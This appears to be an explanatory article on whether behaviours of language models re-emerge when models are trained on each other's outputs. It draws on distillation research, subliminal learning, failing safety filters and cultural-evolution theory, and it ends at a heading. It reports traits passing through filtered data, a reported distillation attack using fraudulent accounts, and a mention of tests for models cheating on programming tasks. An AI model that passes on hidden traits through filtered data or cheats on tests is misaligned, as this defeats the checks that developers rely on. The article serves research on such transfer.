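# Which learned behaviors reliably re-emerge when models are retrained on each other's outputs

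## What it means for a behavior to come back

Developers once trained language models mostly on text written by people, but they increasingly also use text written by other models. A habit of one model, such as flattery, a favorite animal, or a pet phrase, can therefore appear in the next, sometimes even after the developer has tried to remove it. Which habits return reliably, and why, is an open question. One theory is that models copy them faithfully from one another. A rival theory is that each new model develops them again because models share the same tendencies.

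Here, a *trait* is any behavioral tendency that researchers can measure, for instance by asking a model the same hundred questions and counting the answers that show it. When researchers say that traits persist, transfer or re-emerge, they often mean quite different events. To tell these apart, it helps to know how developers build a model and where its training text comes from.

### How developers build a language model

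A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the data for every stage, which few developers do.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes. The training software runs the model over text and adjusts its weights to make each word that actually comes next slightly more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, academic papers and similar sources. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of answering a question.

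Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same calculation as pretraining, but the text consists of example answers, about 2.27 million of them for the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3. Preference optimization comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs and penalizes it for drifting too far from a reference copy. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

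A trait can enter at any of these stages, and the stage matters to anyone who wants to trace or remove it. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the company's interpretability team gave two pretrained Gemini models only SFT and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through the later stages. The two sets scored similarly on most safety tests, including tests for unsafe answers and for cheating on a programming task. This suggests that the later stages add rather little to these traits in Gemini. The team does not extend the finding to other model families, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both sets of models had both.

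### How one model's text becomes another's training data

The most direct route is distillation, which *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) defines as training a model to imitate another model's outputs. The model being imitated is the *teacher*, and the model being trained is the *student*. The student's *base model* is the model it starts from, before any training on the teacher's data. Usually, the teacher answers a large set of questions, and the developer removes the answers that look faulty or undesirable and trains the student on the rest with SFT.

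Olmo 3 learned much of its reasoning from other models' outputs. Two models from Chinese companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the worked reasoning in its SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues then filtered out answers that mentioned other developers, had too many Chinese characters, or expressed Chinese political values in the reasoning. For the preference stage, they paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, because more SFT on the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, while the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it. A model can therefore learn from another model's text what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

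Leading developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses three rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, some teacher and student models are related in ways their developers have not disclosed.

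*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer form of the technique. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merged their abilities into one student through what it calls on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, the specialists supply their own probabilities for each next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities toward theirs. Because the specialists influence the student through these probabilities, a developer who inspects only the text would be looking at the student's writing.

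A company can also feed a model's answers back into training without intending to distill it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reconstructs one such loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often, its answers went into SFT data, and training on those answers strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, but this finding doesn't show how much of the habit those examples caused. Earlier models can also influence preference data, since developers use them to write the competing answers and to rank them.

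The remaining route is the open web, where developers gather most pretraining text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, correcting for known errors in AI-detection software. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

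These shares of pages do not translate directly into shares of training data, because developers choose which pages to keep. DeepSeek, for example, removes mass-produced and templated pages to lower the risk of model collapse, the loss of variety and then of quality that can follow repeated training on model output. The model-written text that remains comes from many unidentified models, and nobody records which models' output each new model was trained on.

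### Four events that go by the same name

Suppose a model compares something to a lighthouse in 60 of every 100 answers, whatever the question is about. An untreated copy of the same base model does this in 2 of every 100. The table gives invented figures for four results that researchers might report as the trait coming back.

| Event | Model under test | Lighthouse answers per 100 | Comparison model | Lighthouse answers per 100 |
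|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Student of the lighthouse model, trained on all its answers | 45 | Student of an untreated teacher | 2 |
| Survival of filtering | Student of the lighthouse model, trained only on answers without lighthouses | 20 | Student of an untreated teacher, with the same filter | 2 |
| Return after removal | Lighthouse model, retrained down to 2, then trained on cookery answers | 30 | Untreated copy with the same cookery training | 2 |
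| Independent arrival | Finished models from two unconnected companies | 14 and 16 | The same two models after pretraining only | 2 and 1 |

Persistence needs no elaborate explanation. The lighthouses are in the data, and the student imitates the data.

It is harder to explain why a behavior survives filtering, because the filter has removed the obvious examples. The filter may have missed milder versions, such as beacons and harbor lights. The remaining answers may carry the trait in patterns that have no visible connection to it, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. Or the student may fall back on tendencies from pretraining wherever the data leave a gap. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows why these explanations need separate tests. A Gemini model trained on a larger Gemini model's answers picked up a habit of doubting that the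 year was 2026. Dropping the questions whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those questions and substituting answers from other models removed the habit. Deleting an example evidently has a different effect from teaching an alternative, even when both remove the offending answers from the data.

A behavior can return after removal even without a teacher model. Suppose a developer trains away a model's habit of mentioning lighthouses until the rate falls to that of an untreated model, and later training on an unrelated subject brings the habit back. The removal training probably suppressed the habit but left much of its basis in the weights. The speed of relearning can also show that removal was incomplete, for example if twenty lighthouse answers restore the habit in the retrained model but an untreated copy needs five hundred to acquire it.

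Independent arrival, in which models develop the same behavior separately, best fits the idea of shared leanings but is the hardest to establish. Two companies' models may show the same habit because both companies trained on answers from a third model or on the same web pages. Undisclosed distillation of the kind that Anthropic alleges would make related models appear unrelated.

### Why the untreated model matters

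All four comparisons depend on a baseline, the rate at which the trait appears in a model that never received it. If an untreated base model flatters the user in 30 of 100 answers, a student that also flatters in 30 has inherited nothing measurable, however strongly its teacher flattered.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to favor owls, then tracked the preference through a series of students. They tested for it with twenty questions that each asked for a choice of animal. The untreated model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, which puts its true rate below 1.3% with 95% confidence. Owls in a descendant's answers are therefore unlikely to reflect a preference the base model already had. The researchers also ran a control series that began with an untreated model and went through the same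 data generation, filtering and training. This control checks whether a trait attributed to the teacher was actually produced by the procedure itself.

### What passes from one generation to the next

Vo and colleagues call such a series a *lineage*: a chain of models in which each writes the training data for the next. One step of the chain is a *generation*. There are two ways to build one. Write M₀ for the original base model, Mₙ for the model of generation n, and Dₙ for the data that its predecessor wrote. In a *restarted* lineage,

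Mₙ = train(M₀, Dₙ),

so every generation begins again from the same base model. In a *continued* lineage,

Mₙ = train(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ),

so every generation begins from its predecessor's weights.

What a result can prove depends on whether each generation restarts from the untreated model or continues from the previous generation's weights. Suppose the third generation of lighthouse models answers only arithmetic questions, and no lighthouse appears in the data it writes. In a restarted lineage, the fourth generation begins at the untreated rate of 2 in 100. If training on that data raises the rate to 20 in 100 while a control lineage stays at 2, something in the arithmetic answers carried the trait. In a continued lineage, the fourth generation starts with the third generation's weights and may keep the trait simply because training on arithmetic didn't remove it, so its persistence is weak evidence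 that the data carried it.

Continued training also lets small changes add up, since each round starts from the model the last one produced. A restart discards those changes and brings back the base model's own tendencies. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran DPO both ways in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They distinguish amplification (the trait grows over the generations), maintenance (it holds) and decay (it fades). Traits could amplify reliably with continued training but mostly did not with restarts, where, as they write of their SFT experiments, "the only information flowing forward is the synthetic dataset".

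Commercial development can resemble either design. A company continues a lineage when it updates a deployed model with new preference data. Pretraining a new model and then fine-tuning it on an older model's answers is closer to restarting one, although the new model's pretraining text may also contain the older model's writing. Vo and colleagues restarted at every generation, and they leave open whether the owl preference would grow without the restart.

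### Three questions for the evidence

To test whether the end point depends on the starting point, imagine two restarted lineages, one beginning at 60 lighthouse answers in 100 and the other at 2. If the next generation scores 40 and 5, the gap has shrunk from 58 points to 35, so *retention per generation*, the share of the gap left after one more step, is about 0.6. If the same rule held at every step, the gap would be under half a point after ten generations, and both lineages would settle near 10 in 100. That shared end point is called an attractor. If retention instead stayed close to 1, the original gap would persist, as expected of a replicator, an item copied accurately enough for its variants to last. A single lineage can't show whether the end point depends on the start. Vo and colleagues still found owls after ten generations, but they could not tell whether the trait was fading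 slowly to nothing or leveling off above zero.

Whether a trait needs a shared base model to spread may well depend on the kind of data. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls passed the preference to students with the same base model, but generally not to students with a different one. Google DeepMind found that traits moved through ordinary written answers between Gemini models that did not share a starting point. A trait that needs a shared base model has no obvious way to spread beyond one family of models, but one that ordinary text can carry could reach any model trained on that text.

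A good filter is enough to stop a trait that does not return once its examples are removed from the training data. If the trait does return, the cause may be the remaining answers, weights left over from earlier training, or the base model's own tendencies, and testing each requires a different experiment. Replacing the teacher's answers with another model's tests whether the remaining answers are the cause. Restarting from an untreated base model removes the leftover weights. Giving an untreated model the same training without the teacher's answers shows how much of the trait would have appeared anyway.

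## Copying or convergence: two theories of how traditions last

Biologists and anthropologists have long disagreed about why folktales, recipes and religious beliefs can last for centuries. One camp holds that people copy them, roughly as cells copy genes. The other holds that people take in only part of what they hear and fill in the rest, and that a tale keeps its shape because different listeners fill it in the same way. Both theories apply to any chain of learners, including a series of models each trained on the last one's outputs.

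### Memes as replicators

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for anything that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. As Blackmore explains in *Gene and Meme* (2024), Dawkins's general point was that selection will shape any population whose members vary, leave different numbers of copies, and resemble what they came from. Genes are one replicator that meets these conditions, and Dawkins proposed that memes are another.

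A replicator spreads because it is good at getting copied, whether or not it benefits its carrier. Blackmore's example comes from Hofhuis and Boudry, who studied the witch trials in the German city of Trier and found that no group gained much from them, not even the persecutors. They concluded that beliefs about witches had evolved to spread well while harming the people who held them. If the traits of language models spread this way, a habit could last for many generations even if no developer or user wanted it.

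Replicators need accurate copying because errors undo the effects of selection. For example, selection might raise type A's share from 50% to 60% in a population of As and Bs. If each item produces its own type 99% of the time, the next generation is 59.8% A, which preserves nearly all of the gain. If each item produces its own type only 80% of the time, the next generation is 56% A. At that rate, after ten generations without further selection, less than a tenth of a percentage point of the gain is left, so small advantages disappear before others can build on them.

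Human imitation is far less accurate than the copying of DNA. Blackmore accepts this, but argues that imitation has been accurate enough to build complex cultures, and that writing and digital storage have made copying more accurate. She also distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for it. Someone who sings a tune they have heard is copying a product, and can pass on the previous singer's mistakes. A factory that presses many disks from one master is copying instructions, so a scratch on one disk doesn't affect the others.

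Language models have counterparts to both. A student trained on its teacher's answers learns from the product. In a continued lineage, each generation starts with an exact copy of its predecessor's weights, which are more like a master disk, but the next round of training changes them.

### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that most culture does not spread by copying. In an example from 2000, which Blackmore retells, each person in a chain redraws the previous person's picture. If the original is a random scribble, the drawings get steadily further from it. If it is a slightly crooked five-pointed star, they tend toward a regular star, because people recognize the shape and draw the one they already know. An outsider could put the scribbles in the order people drew them, but could not do this with the stars.

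Sperber argues that a drawing of a star lasts as it is passed from person to person because people don't copy the lines in front of them. Dawkins drew the opposite lesson, that recognizing a familiar shape makes transmission more accurate by correcting errors. They agree about what the drawings look like but disagree about where the information comes from. Boudry, in work that Blackmore also discusses, asks whether the message was new to the receiver. By this test, a surprising message counts as replication even if the receiver needs prior knowledge to make sense of it, but a drawing that merely triggers a shape the receiver already knew does not. Comparing a language model with an untreated copy can help distinguish a triggered habit from a copied one.

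*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) develops the objection into a general account of "cultural attraction", in which learners both preserve and rebuild what they learn. For example, a student taking notes corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning directly.

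Color words show how a tradition can stay stable when each learner rebuilds it. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, and their color vision pulls them toward a typical red rather than the first shade they heard named or an average of them all. Human color vision varies little, so speakers converge on much the same meaning. Color vision doesn't pull learners toward a typical "crimson" or "indigo" in this way, and the meanings of those words vary more from person to person.

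The forms that learners converge on in this way are called attractors. Because learners' changes tend in the same direction, a tradition can be stable even when no single act of transmission is accurate. Claidière and colleagues contrast this with the stability that comes from learners averaging over several examples or all following the same few people. Averaging also cancels errors, but it favors whatever was common to begin with, while a shared tendency favors particular content.

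### Counting what each variant produces

To compare attraction with selection, Claidière and colleagues write both as a table that they call an evolutionary causal matrix. Each row stands for a variant now, and each column for a variant at the next step. The entry Iᵢⱼ is the average number of items of type j that one item of type i adds. If Fᵢ is the current share of type i, the next share of type A is

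F_A(next) = Σᵢ Fᵢ Iᵢ_A / Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢ Iᵢⱼ,

or the new items of type A divided by all new items. One of their examples, with invented numbers, is the Latin word "data" after English speakers borrowed it.

| One use now | New uses of "dar-ta" | New uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

People who hear "dar-ta" often turn it into "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better, and they rarely do the reverse. "Day-ta" rises from 0.1% of all uses to 86%, where it levels off after 40 steps. Each use of "dar-ta" adds nine uses in total, compared with 5.1 for "day-ta", but four of those nine are "day-ta", so comparing the totals alone would predict the wrong winner.

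Darwinian selection fits the same format when nearly all the influence lies on the diagonal, meaning that each type produces almost only its own type. With 4 for A, 5 for B and 0.001 in the other two cells, B takes over because it leaves more copies, and A survives only as a rare error. Claidière and colleagues therefore call selection a special case of attraction, since a selected trait is an attractor that spreads mostly through copies of itself.

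The mathematics supports that claim but settles little about culture, because the matrix format can express any pattern of influence and so rules none out. Claidière and colleagues offer the matrices only as a sketch, and leave how much copying and how much rebuilding happens in each case to be determined from evidence.

In another of their examples, both diagonal entries are zero. A remembered folktale leads to tellings, and tellings lead to memories, but no memory directly produces another memory. A restarted lineage of models has the same structure because the weights produce text and the text shapes the next model's weights. A trait has to get through both steps to persist.

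### A worked example with two variants

A simpler case shows how much difference accuracy makes. Let each item produce exactly one successor, so that each row of the matrix adds up to 1 and its entries become probabilities. Suppose A yields A 90% of the time and B yields A 30% of the time. If p is the current share of A, the next share is

p′ = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The share stops changing when p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.75, so every lineage ends at 75% A, wherever it began. The 0.6 that multiplies p is the retention per generation, so after ten generations 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of any initial difference between two lineages is left.

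Now suppose A yields A 99% of the time and B yields A 1% of the time, so that p′ = 0.01 + 0.98p. Retention is 0.98, so 82% of the initial difference remains after ten generations. These lineages also converge on 50% A, but so slowly that half of the difference remains after 34 generations. The table shows the percentage of A for lineages that start with only A or only B.

| Generation | 90/30 rule, starting with A | 90/30 rule, starting with B | 99/1 rule, starting with A | 99/1 rule, starting with B |
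|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 59 | 97 | 3 |
| 10 | 75 | 75 | 91 | 9 |

In general, if type A produces A with probability a and type B produces A with probability b, retention is a − b and the end point is b/(1 − a + b). Retention and end point can vary separately. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, retention is again 0.6, but the lineages end at 50% A because neither type has an advantage. With 99.9% and 0.3%, they end at 75% A, as in the 90/30 case, but retention is 0.996. After ten generations, 96% of the initial difference remains, so a short experiment could easily miss the convergence toward 75%.

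These figures are averages, and they assume the probabilities stay the same across generations. A real lineage would also vary by chance, so researchers need several lineages from each starting point to estimate either number.

### Whether selection needs accurate copying

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) grant for the sake of argument that people copy badly and rebuild what they learn. They use three mathematical models to show why selection is still important.

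In one model, learners misjudge another person's belief 20% of the time. If each learner copied one person, retention would be 0.6 and any population would soon be split about evenly between beliefs A and B. But suppose each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common. If everyone currently believes B, only about 2% of learners end up with A, a tenth of the individual error rate. Two groups that start with different beliefs can therefore keep them, even though individual judgments are unreliable.

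Something similar could happen in a lineage of models if a developer sampled ten answers to each question and trained the student only on the most common one. A lasting difference between lineages would then be weak evidence that students copy individual answers accurately.

Another model combines strong attractors with weak selection. It represents a belief about the moon as a number from 0 (the moon is a being with intentions) to 1 (it is a big rock). Learners find mixed beliefs hard to hold, so they shift beliefs below a threshold toward 0 and beliefs above it toward 1. They are also slightly more likely to learn from people whose beliefs are closer to 1. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, each shift covers half of the remaining distance, while the preference for learning from people with higher numbers is at most 5%.

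The attractors soon split the population's continuous range of beliefs into two distinct types, which then compete as replicators would. From then on, the weak preference determines the outcome. It raises the odds of the "rock" belief by about 5% per step, so the belief grows from 40% to 90% of the population in roughly 53 steps.

Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that this result depends on two special assumptions, that selection happens to favor one of the attractors and that no learner near an attractor can ever escape it (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*). Claidière and Sperber's own model drops both assumptions. In their example, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day and lean toward 5 or 25, but prefer to learn from those who smoke 10 (Buskell, 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). Smokers gather around 5 and 25 without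 that preference, but around 10 when it is strong. The outcome depends on the relative strength of attraction and selection, so Henrich and Boyd's result does not hold in general.

Henrich and Boyd's remaining model asks whether improvements can build up without accurate copying. N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. The typical attempt falls short by an amount α, and the attempts scatter around that value by an amount β. Average skill then changes in each generation by

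Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

so it rises whenever N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical shortfall is three times the scatter, 12 learners are enough. If it is five times the scatter, it takes 84. Nobody makes an exact copy, but a few learners beat the original by luck, and everyone then copies the best of them.

Distillation is similar when a developer samples many answers and keeps the best. Quality could therefore rise over several generations even if every student imitated its teacher poorly, but a trait that nobody selects for would not benefit in this way.

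### How far apart the camps are

Acerbi and Mesoudi think the two camps are compatible and differ only in focus. They trace much of the quarrel to two meanings of "attraction". The narrow sense covers only the changes that learners make to what they receive. The extended sense, which they attribute to Claidière and colleagues, covers any change with a direction, including selection. They argue that the extended sense adds little because existing models of cultural evolution already include both learners' changes and selection. With the narrow sense, researchers can ask how much learners rebuild each kind of trait.

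Experiments with chains of people show that rebuilding can strongly shape what gets passed on. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe one by Xu and colleagues in which the first participant learned random pairings of invented words and colors, and each later participant learned the pairings the previous one produced. Over 13 generations, the words came to divide up the colors much as real languages do. The study is part of research on iterated learning, which also includes a mathematical theory of learners taught by other learners.

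Eriksson and Coultas tested rebuilding and selection separately. In one experiment, participants retold stories from memory, and in another they chose which stories to pass on unaltered. Disgusting material did better in both. The less disgusting material disappeared when people only chose stories, but some of it survived when they retold them. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this as a sign that selection had the larger effect.

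How much copying researchers find also depends on how finely they define a trait. Two tellings of Cinderella share a plot but few exact sentences, so the plot seems copied and the wording seems rebuilt. Similarly, a model might often mention lighthouses, while models trained on its outputs write about beacons and harbor lights. A researcher who counts the word "lighthouse" would find that the trait had faded, but one who counts coastal imagery would find that it had persisted.

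In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018) argue that their theory does more than rename older ideas. In biology, one set of mechanisms copies genes, and a largely separate environment determines which genes succeed. They argue that culture has no such division, because the same mental processes both keep a tradition stable and change it. Fine-tuning resembles culture in this respect, because the weight updates that bring a teacher's habit into a student also combine it with the student's existing tendencies.

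The dispute has softened since then. In *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, Acerbi (2025) describes much of his work as inspired by attraction theory, including models in which culture stays stable without copying or selection.

### What an attractor can explain

Buskell finds four meanings of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant whose share is growing, and an equilibrium at which a population settles. In simple cases these coincide, but selection can make them differ. In the smoking model, a strong preference for learning from people who smoke 10 cigarettes can bring the population to 10, even though individuals still tend toward 5 and 25.

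The two-variant example shows the same separation between the equilibrium, 75% A, and the individual pattern behind it, the probabilities of 90% and 30%. A filter that discarded half of the A items in every generation would lower the equilibrium to 50% without changing either probability. A habit that many released models share could therefore reflect a common leaning or similar choices by their developers.

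Critics have also accused attraction theory of circular reasoning, in which a belief is common because it is an attractor and is an attractor because it is common. Whitehouse complained in 1996 of "a certain tautology". Scott-Phillips and colleagues answer that an attractor, like life expectancy, only describes a pattern. They say the explanation has to come from factors of attraction, which are causes that researchers can test separately.

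Their best example is Olivier Morin's study of portraits. People notice a direct gaze more readily than an averted one, so direct gazes should gradually become more common in portraits wherever custom lets painters choose. Morin found that trend in both Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea.

Memetics faces the same charge in *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution* (The Philosophers' Magazine), which faults it for having no theory of why some memes succeed and others fail. Attraction theory at least points to where an explanation might lie. But in *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, Buskell argues that it still lacks tools for building models and hypotheses that are more specific than its broad framework but more general than its individual case studies.

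It would also be circular to say that language models flatter because flattery is an attractor. A testable version would name a cause, such as the amount of flattery in the pretraining text, and predict that changing that amount changes the rate of flattery at which lineages settle.

### What each theory predicts for lineages of models

A now stands for an answer that shows a trait, and B for one that does not. The 99/1 rule represents a student that copies the trait, and the 90/30 rule represents one that largely rebuilds it.

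Filtering affects the two cases differently. Discarding half of the A answers in every generation lowers the end point from 50% to 2% under the 99/1 rule, but only from 75% to 50% under the 90/30 rule. If the filter removed every A answer, each new student would still produce A 30% of the time under the 90/30 rule, compared with 1% under the 99/1 rule. A copied trait could also survive because the filter missed it, but only a shared leaning should produce the trait in a control lineage as well.

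Changing the base model should change the leanings. Suppose that with a new base model, A yields A 70% of the time and B yields A 10% of the time. Retention is still 0.6, but every lineage now ends at 25% instead of 75%. If students copied the trait accurately, changing the base model would matter little as long as the new model could learn the trait from the data.

That last condition may explain why the owl preference that Cloud and colleagues studied generally did not pass to students with a different base model. The untreated model in Vo and colleagues' study showed no preference for owls, so these results fit copying that works only between closely matched models better than they fit attraction. To support attraction, a study would have to show that lineages with the new base model settle at a different rate of the behavior, whatever rate they start from.

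Researchers can also test the two theories without a long lineage by looking at the direction of errors. They can train students on teachers that show the trait at very different rates and check whether the students' rates shift away from their teachers' rates and toward the same value.

| Test | If students copy the trait | If students rebuild it from shared leanings |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | Lineages stay apart for many generations; 82% of the difference is left after ten | Lineages soon reach the same rate; 0.6% of the difference is left after ten |
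| Filtering in every generation | Removing half of the examples nearly eliminates the trait, unless it also travels in patterns the filter misses | The trait becomes less common but keeps returning, and it also appears in control lineages |
| A different base model | Little changes, provided the new model can learn the trait from the data | Lineages settle at a new rate, which depends on the new model's leanings |
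| Direction of errors | Errors are rare and have no preferred direction | Errors lean toward the same form, whatever the teacher's rate |

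## What mathematical models predict about learners trained by learners

The two-variant example assumed probabilities of 90% and 30%. In mathematical models of iterated learning, such probabilities follow from a learner's initial biases and how much evidence it sees.

### Why chains of Bayesian learners end at the prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyze a chain of people learning a language. The first learner hears some sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language they came from, and uses that language to produce sentences for the next learner. In a restarted lineage, the training data correspond to the sentences, and a pattern of behavior corresponds to the language.

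A Bayesian learner combines two quantities. The *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. The *likelihood* is how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the learner's probability for each hypothesis after seeing the data. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

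where P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. A hypothesis with a low prior can still win, but the learner needs more evidence to adopt it.

The learner then chooses one hypothesis to act on. Suppose it samples from the posterior, so it picks a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% about 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish prove that in a long chain of such learners, the probability of picking each hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

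To see why, imagine many chains running side by side, and suppose that the current learners already hold each hypothesis in proportion to its prior. The data they produce then have probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner picks h is

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h).

P(d) cancels, and for any one hypothesis the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1, so chains that match the prior continue to match it. If learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, and the chain doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm, then by a standard theorem the proportions approach a single stable distribution from every starting point. Here that distribution is the prior. Intuitively, this happens because the prior influences the chain in every generation, while the first data influence it only once.

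The theorem fails if two languages are so different that speakers of one never produce anything that fits the other. In this limiting case of the model, learners never switch languages, so copying is perfect and the first learner's language lasts forever.

People in one experiment behaved much as the theory predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 study by Kalish and colleagues in which chains of participants learned how one quantity depends on another. Within one to four generations, the chains converged on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first participant had learned.

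### How the amount of data sets the pace

Let θ be the rate of a habit, such as the fraction of a model's answers that mention a lighthouse. Give each learner a prior for θ called Beta(1, 9), whose density is proportional to (1 − θ)⁸. Its average is 10%, and it carries as much weight as ten earlier answers, one of them with a lighthouse. If k of n new answers mention lighthouses, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 9 + n − k), which just adds the new counts to the old ones, and its average is (1 + k)/(10 + n). A teacher with rate θ produces nθ lighthouse answers on average, so the student's expected rate is

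θ′ = (1 + nθ)/(10 + n).

The rate stops changing at 10% for any number of examples, n. Retention per generation is n/(10 + n), which is 0.5 with 10 examples and 0.99 with 990. The table shows the expected rate, in percent, for lineages that start at 90%.

| Generation | 10 examples | 100 examples | 990 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 50 | 83 | 89 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 88 |
| 10 | 10 | 41 | 82 |
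| 100 | 10 | 10 | 39 |

After ten generations, learners given ten examples appear to converge to their prior, while learners given 990 appear to copy the previous generation, even though both have the same prior and learning rule. With 990 examples, the gap between the learners' behavior and their prior takes 69 generations to halve. Researchers therefore can't use persistence over a few generations to distinguish convergence from copying unless they also vary the amount of data.

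Retention depends on the number of examples relative to the weight of the prior. Beta(100, 900) also averages 10%, but it weighs as much as 1,000 answers, so retention with 990 examples falls to about 0.5. Researchers could estimate this weight for a real model. If retention were 0.6 with 300 examples, the weight would be 200, and the formula would predict a retention of 0.94 with 3,000 examples. Two short experiments could test that prediction. The count should include only answers in which the habit could have appeared, which may be a small part of the training set.

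Griffiths and Kalish checked the general claim by simulating learners who chose among 260 possible languages after seeing one to ten examples. With more examples, each language lasted longer before the chain switched to another, but the share of time the chain spent on each language still matched the prior.

The theorem concerns proportions across many chains, and the rate in any single chain keeps changing from one generation to the next. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, about 13% of chains would show a rate above 20% in any given late generation, purely by chance.

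### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. This change can turn a slight bias into a behavior that nearly all learners show.

Griffiths and Kalish analyze a case with two hypotheses, A and B, in which each learner sees one example. Half of all examples fit A and B equally well. The other half distinguish them, but the teacher gets 5% of these wrong. The prior probability is 60% for A and 40% for B.

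A learner that sees an uninformative example always picks A, because the prior favors A and the example favors neither option. A learner that sees an informative example picks the option it supports. If the teacher has B, the student therefore picks A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%. If the teacher has A, the student picks B only when the teacher makes an error on an informative example, which has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. In the long run, A's share is 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5), or about 95%. Learners that sampled from the posterior instead would have settled at 60%.

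A ends up at the same 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, because the result depends only on which hypothesis has the higher prior. If the prior for A were 49%, A would fall to 5%. Two base models with almost identical leanings could therefore produce lineages that strongly favor opposite hypotheses.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found the same exaggeration with more hypotheses. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which makes 256 possible languages. Only four are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior makes each of these just 1.7 times as probable as a language that puts every meaning in a different class. The four regular languages have a combined prior probability of about 2.3%. In chains of maximizing learners, their combined probability rises to 58% when each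 learner sees ten examples, and 84% when each sees three. Learners that see fewer examples have more gaps to fill, and they fill them with whatever is slightly more probable under the prior.

For samplers, the amount of data thus changes only the speed of convergence, but for maximizers it also changes the end point. Inferring a strong bias from a common behavior also becomes risky. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a review that draws on the three researchers' later 2007 paper, concludes that the strength of a learning bias may be unrelated to how strongly it appears in the world's languages. Likewise, an untreated base language model's rate of flattery need not predict where its lineage settles, even if no teacher's trait survives.

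Maximizing may be the closer analogy for neural networks. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which small networks also exaggerated their biases. Ten networks in each of 300 generations learned the meanings of quantifiers, words like "all" and "some". Individual networks find a quantifier easier to learn if it is monotone, which roughly means that adding more cases never turns a true statement false, or never turns a false one true. Chains that began with random quantifiers magnified this bias.

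### How repeated distillation simplifies what a model learns

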